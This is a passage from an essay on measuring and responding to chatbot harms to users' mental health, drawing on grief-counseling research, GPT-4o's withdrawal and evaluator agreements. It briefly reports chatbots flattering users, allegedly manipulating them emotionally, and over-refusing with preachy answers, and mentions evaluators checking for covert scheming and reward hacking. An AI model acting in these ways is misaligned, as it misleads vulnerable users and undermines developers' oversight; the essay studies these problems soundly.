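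If sleep and mood were normal until weeks after the heavy use began, early illness is a less likely explanation. Better evidence would come from changes unrelated to the user's health. A company that releases a new version to randomly chosen users could ask many users, both with and without the new version, for permission to check their hospital records. Any difference in admissions between the two groups beyond chance would then be due to the chatbot.

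Harm to someone who was already ill is no less real. If a chatbot persuades a man whose schizophrenia has been stable for years that his medication is poison, it has harmed him, even though it would not have harmed most people. The high-risk pupils in MYRIAD were worth studying for the same reason.

### Proposals for surveillance and duties to report

Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases in a short standard form, and that patients be able to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to health records, including hospital admissions, compulsory treatment, changes in medication and self-harm. Because the data are sensitive, Morrin recommends removing names, keeping identifying details separate and limiting access.

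Linked records would be more informative than either source alone, because a transcript may look alarming when the user is calm, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Morrin also wants researchers to measure how sure people are of their belief after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night. These changes are much more common than psychotic episodes, so an ordinary trial could detect them. People who volunteered for surveillance could also take part in supervised experiments that compare, for example, more and less sycophantic settings.

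Morrin says that surveillance would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians' reports alone will not do this, because they include cases but not the number of similar people who used chatbots and stayed well. Researchers also need to ask patients admitted for other reasons, or people who were never admitted, about their chatbot use. They should ask everyone the same questions, since a psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot played a role will ask about it more persistently.

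Existing reporting laws provide only part of this information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health. But a developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and it may reasonably doubt that its model caused them. A California law passed in 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in crisis or because the chatbot has become better at recognizing them, and it does not show what happened to users after the referral.

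## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

Trials, transcript searches and case reports will raise some false alarms, and acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In the 2000s, for example, many psychologists wrongly came to believe that 38 percent of people who received grief counseling would have done better without it.

### How a false alarm spread

The figure came from Barry Fortner's 1999 doctoral dissertation at the University of Memphis. Larson and Hoyt (2007), in *What has become of grief counseling?*, found that it rested on an unorthodox, unpublished analysis of ten studies. The statistical technique came from another student's master's thesis, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study* (2007), a press release about their work. Nobody had peer-reviewed the analysis or the technique.

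In 2000 the psychologist Robert Neimeyer summarized the finding in *Death Studies*. Most later authors cited Neimeyer and not the dissertation, so they probably never looked at the data. Relias Media's *Timeline* traces the claim from there to *Newsweek*, which reported in June 2007 that four in ten bereaved people would have been better off without counseling. Other accounts said that 38 percent of clients deteriorated because of counseling. These claims differ because people who would have been better off without counseling may still have improved, only more slowly.

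The technique estimated deterioration from the spread of scores in the treated and control groups, but it took no account of chance differences in the spread, which are large in small studies. Suppose that counseling helps every client by 1.3 points, that scores have an SD of 10, and that a study has 20 people in each group. The measured SDs could easily be 11 with counseling and 9.5 without it. A gap at least that large in this direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Someone who took the whole gap as real would calculate

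SD of the effects: √(11² − 9.5²) = 5.5 points.

On a bell curve with an average of 1.3 and an SD of 5.5, 41 percent of clients fall below zero. Someone relying on this calculation would conclude that counseling had harmed those clients, although it had helped everyone.

Larson and Hoyt arranged for the American Psychological Association to have experts review the dissertation, and the reviewers agreed that the analysis was fatally flawed. Fortner later told Larson that the printed formula also contained a sign error, which would turn the 41 percent in this example into 59.

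The claim that grief counseling causes harm had no basis, but that does not mean counseling works well. In *Let's Be Realistic*, Bonanno and Lilienfeld (2008) noted that three published reviews had found average benefits of 0.43, 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, compared with about 0.80 for psychotherapy in general. They argued that most bereaved people recover without treatment, and that counselors should concentrate on the 10 to 15 percent with extreme or lasting grief. In response to such figures, Larson said that many of the weaker studies had recruited people two or more years after their loss, who may not resemble those who seek help. Both sides agree that people who seek counseling for their grief benefit more, which seems the safest conclusion.

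The false alarm put support for bereavement services at risk. In Relias Media's *Grief counseling should be supported despite bad rap*, Larson recalls hearing people ask why anyone should fund the services if they were harmful.

### Which suspected harms held up

Grief counseling was on the list of potentially harmful therapies that Lilienfeld published in 2007. Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, re-examined the list using more than 70 reports and over 500 statistical results. This is the work that its authors later described in Scientific American. They applied four tests:

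1. Were the statistics reported correctly? Errors were rare, but Scientific American adds that fewer than 20 percent of the results came with enough information to check.
2. Were the studies large enough to detect a plausible effect?
3. Were there too many significant results? If studies have a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect, about 30 in every 100 should find it. If 70 do, researchers have probably published selectively or searched their data until something turned up.
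4. Did the data fit harm better than no effect or a benefit? This test can separate good evidence that a treatment does nothing from a simple lack of data.

Most of the results were ambiguous. The table summarizes the conclusions that University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* reports.

| Treatment | Evidence of harm | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|
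| Critical incident stress debriefing | Fairly consistent, possibly substantial | Not convincing |
| Scared Straight | Fairly consistent, possibly substantial | Not convincing |
| DARE | Harm unlikely | Lacking |
| Grief counseling | Harm unlikely | Promising |
| Boot camps for conduct disorder | Too little data | Too little data |

"Possibly substantial" applies mainly when the researchers selected results pessimistically. The re-examination also cannot correct flaws in the trials it includes, so the doubts about the debriefing trials remain.

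DARE, the police-led drug education program, shows how an ineffective treatment can get a reputation for being dangerous. Jarrett cites a 2002 report by Chudley Werch and Deborah Owen that linked DARE to more alcohol abuse. One plausible explanation was that lessons covering many drugs at once might leave students thinking that alcohol and cigarettes are not so bad. The wider evidence does not support the link, so a school that drops DARE should not tell parents that the program made their children drink.

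### Grading a finding about AI

Lilienfeld's list included well-supported harms, weak suspicions and at least one mistake. To tell such cases apart, developers can ask five questions about any finding that an AI behavior does harm. For each question, the table gives an example of a finding that falls short.

| Question | A finding that falls short |
|---|---|
| Did researchers assign people at random? | Heavier ChatGPT users did worse on loneliness and dependence, but they chose how much to use it |
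| Has an independent team found the same thing? | A drop in satisfaction with social life after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot comes from one trial |
| Did researchers fix the outcome in advance? | The difference in apologies after supportive and critical advice was an exploratory result |
| Is the effect large enough to matter? | Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by only 0.10 SD |
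| Is the model, or at least the behavior, still in use? | The 19 percent slowdown among programmers came from tools of early 2025 |

Falling short on one question does not make a finding wrong. It does change how likely the finding is to be right, sometimes by a lot. Imagine that researchers test 100 suspected harms, of which 20 are real. If each trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real harm and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they will find 16 real harms and raise 4 false alarms:

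16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 80 percent of findings correct.

If small trials detect only 20 percent of the real harms, they will produce 4 true findings and 4 false ones, so half will be wrong. Choosing the outcome afterward is worse. With 20 unrelated outcomes to choose from, the 64 percent risk calculated earlier gives about 51 false alarms. Even if researchers found every real harm, only 20 of 71 findings, or 28 percent, would be correct.

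Replication helps greatly in separating real harms from false alarms. If an independent team repeats the 20 trials in the first case, about 13 of the real harms will appear again, compared with an average of 0.2 of the false alarms. But the second team has to collect new data. Researchers who repeated Neimeyer's summary made the claim about grief counseling look better supported without adding any evidence.

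The question about the model arises only with AI, and the answer can change quickly. Outside researchers can still test GPT-4o, which some users were distressed to lose, because OpenAI kept offering it to developers after removing it from ChatGPT. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), that access ends on January 14, 2027. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat an experiment on the original model unless the company makes an exception. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Experiments on those models could therefore be repeated later if researchers can use the stored copies.

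### Why practice changes slowly

In 2002, Rose and colleagues recommended ending compulsory debriefing. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, advised against routine single-session debriefing in 2005. In 2018, it told services not to offer debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. The 2005 guideline came 22 years after Mitchell introduced the method and eight years after the burn trial.

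Practice did not always change to match the evidence. When the re-examination of Lilienfeld's list appeared, its co-author Yevgeny Botanov said that people seeking help were still receiving treatments on the list, and that agencies and governments were still paying for them. Podcasts and television shows promoted both debriefing and Scared Straight.

Testimonials help keep such treatments going. The Wisconsin press release quotes a counselor with 20 years' experience whose grieving clients "consistently report that our work together is enormously beneficial". He may well be right about grief counseling, but many people who had debriefing also said it helped them.

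Sincere conviction is another reason. In a 2006 survey of 181 American psychologists that Jarrett describes, 28 percent did not know that psychotherapy could have negative effects, and some who thought they knew the research did poorly when tested on it. Lambert found that clinicians resisted systems that tracked their clients' progress. He asks why someone who believes they are an excellent therapist would collect data "that can only bring you down". Therapists may also lose income if the results are poor.

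In the United States, no agency like the Food and Drug Administration has to approve a psychological treatment before people use it, so someone who suspects harm often has to prove it. The psychoanalyst Peter Fonagy thinks this proof should be as rigorous as the proof of benefit for an established treatment, and should specify who is harmed. Lilienfeld put the burden of proof on those who offer the treatment. Fonagy's standard protects useful treatments from errors like the one about grief counseling, but it could also let a harmful treatment continue for decades because nobody has paid for a good trial. It seems better to let the standard depend on the response being considered. A developer needs much less evidence to change a default setting for a month than to withdraw a product that people rely on.

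Like therapists, AI developers earn more when people use their services more, but they can correct a harmful practice faster. OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, whereas no one can make thousands of therapists unlearn a method. OpenAI acted quickly because the flattery was obvious. When a harm feels like help, nobody complains about it, so developers may leave it in place for as long as therapists would.

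### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes what happened next. In late September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Two weeks later, more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its headquarters. By October 11, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep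 the model.

One reading is that the protests show dependence. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model themselves. Families had begun suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users over long conversations. On this reading, the users' distress is a symptom of the harm and is no argument for keeping the model.

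Outsiders may instead have dismissed a real benefit. Some autistic users said they had relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and put them into words. A study of nearly 1,500 posts found that some people who wanted to keep the model valued it as a companion, while others had built their work around it. Protest alone doesn't show that people were addicted, since people also protest when a city closes a library or a bus route.

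The protests fit both readings, and each may be true of different people. They show only how strongly some users felt, because users who were relieved or indifferent had no reason to hold a vigil. OpenAI's main figure, that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, does not settle the question either. That share would be 100,000 people in every 100 million. Campaigners replied that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. A figure collected under those conditions understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, and popularity does not measure harm or benefit.

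OpenAI could have learned more by retiring GPT-4o for a random half of willing users in February and for the rest in August. In May, researchers could have asked both groups how they were sleeping and working, and who they had spent time with. If those without the model were doing better, dependence would be the more likely explanation. If they were doing worse and had found nothing to replace it, the campaigners would have a strong case.

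OpenAI said it was retiring the model because most users had moved on and newer models had better personalities and more controls. It did not present the retirement as a response to harm, so the episode is a poor precedent for acting on evidence of harm, though it does show how people react when they lose a model.

### Choosing a response

Withdrawal is the most drastic of several responses, and the others are usually cheaper and easier to undo.

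| Response | Main advantage | Main cost or weakness | How easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the default | Reaches nearly everyone without effort on their part | Some users lose behavior they wanted | Very easy |
| Offer a choice | Respects differences between users | People at risk may choose the harmful version | Very easy |
| Warn | Cheap, and takes nothing away | May not change the behavior's influence | Very easy |
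| Restrict to some users or topics | Can concentrate on those at risk | Mistakes about who is at risk, and resentment | Fairly easy |
| Withdraw | Stops the behavior completely in that product | Removes the benefits too, and may cause distress | Hard once users have moved on |

OpenAI now lets users choose a base style for ChatGPT, such as Friendly, and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. Choice works well when people can tell what is good for them, but many prefer a chatbot that takes their side. It would be better to make the less sycophantic version the default and let users adjust its tone, without offering a setting that makes it agree with everything. Warmth and agreement can be separated because, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's agreement rather than its warmth made people surer they were right.

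In the experiment that tested warning labels, they did not reduce the influence of a chatbot that took sides. Labels are attractive because they take little effort to add, but a developer that adds one and does nothing else has probably left most of the harm in place.

Restrictions can be limited to the users who are doing badly. In Lambert's system, therapy clients answer a few questions before each session, and software compares their progress with that of similar clients. Normally, Lambert says, about 20 percent of those who fall behind end up worse than they started, but alerting the therapist and suggesting changes can reduce this to about 5 percent. A chatbot could ask consenting users a few questions each month about their sleep and friendships, and respond differently to those who are doing badly. The developer would still need a trial to show that the different response helped.

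The choice also depends on how likely the harm is to be real. In this invented example, a real harm costs users 100 points a month. Changing the default prevents 60 percent of it but costs 10 points in lost benefits. Withdrawal prevents all of it but costs 35. If the chance that the harm is real is p, the expected gains are

changing the default: 60p − 10

withdrawing: 100p − 35.

| Chance that the harm is real | Change the default | Withdraw |
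|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −4 | −25 |
| 30 percent | +8 | −5 |
| 90 percent | +44 | +55 |

When the evidence is weak, a developer should only collect more. At a 30 percent probability that the harm is real, changing the default is worthwhile but withdrawing the behavior is not. Withdrawal becomes the better choice only above 62.5 percent. These thresholds would be lower for a severe harm. If a behavior might encourage suicide, a developer should restrict it long before anyone has replicated a trial. Reversible responses also let a developer test whether the harm is real by introducing the new default for a random half of users, an advantage the formulas don't include.

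### The harm that caution can do

Events in China show the harm that abruptly withdrawing AI companions can do. New rules that took effect there on July 15, 2026 prohibit humanlike AI services from flattering users excessively or inducing emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, and ban virtual partners for minors. That day, at least two major platforms removed companions that users had created, including companions created by adults.

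*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (Jiang Outong, 2026) draws on interviews with more than ten people who had lost an AI companion. One woman had spent three days tuning her companion's voice and had talked to it on her commute for over a year. She missed the shutdown announcement and found the companion gone when she wanted to talk to it just after a relative died. A student saw the notice on July 3, 12 days before the shutdown. Another woman paid to export 35,000 messages and rebuilt her companion on a different service within days.

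Interviews with distressed users cannot show whether the companions had been good for them or how common such distress was. But they suggest that suddenly removing companions may take support from people when they most need it, while the most determined users move elsewhere. A platform could have stopped new users from creating companions, given existing users several months to leave, and made it easy to save their conversations.

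Caution can also make ordinary answers worse. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to reduce unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its newer models. A chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with a crisis number may discourage people from saying how they feel. One that always defends the friend a user complains about may push the user to apologize to someone who mistreats them. Developers should therefore test a safer version against the old one for harm from too much caution as well as too little, measuring the same outcomes over the same follow-up period.

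### Whether outside evaluators study effects on users

Developers choose what to test and what to publish, so outsiders need a way to check. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave independent evaluators more access to their internal work. The published plans mostly concern the dangers of the models themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR will get employee-like access and publish risk assessments. These may cover topics similar to that of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined whether AI could speed up AI research enough to create catastrophic risks.

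OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR for misbehavior in a large training run, and Goodfire for problems in models' internal workings.

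Transluce comes closest to addressing users' welfare. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted). A good test for manipulation could catch a chatbot that pressures a lonely user to stay. But the reviewers will examine models, transcripts and tests, and the terms don't provide for following up with people who use ChatGPT. The reviewers also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

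Critics think the access is too narrow even for its stated purpose. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

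None of the published terms covers whether users end up better or worse off. Catastrophic risks may well deserve priority, but the same kind of access could also be used to study effects on users. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. An agreement that covered effects on users would let evaluators see which outcomes a company plans to measure in its A/B tests before the tests begin, check the results for every outcome afterward, and contact consenting users, including those who have stopped using the product.
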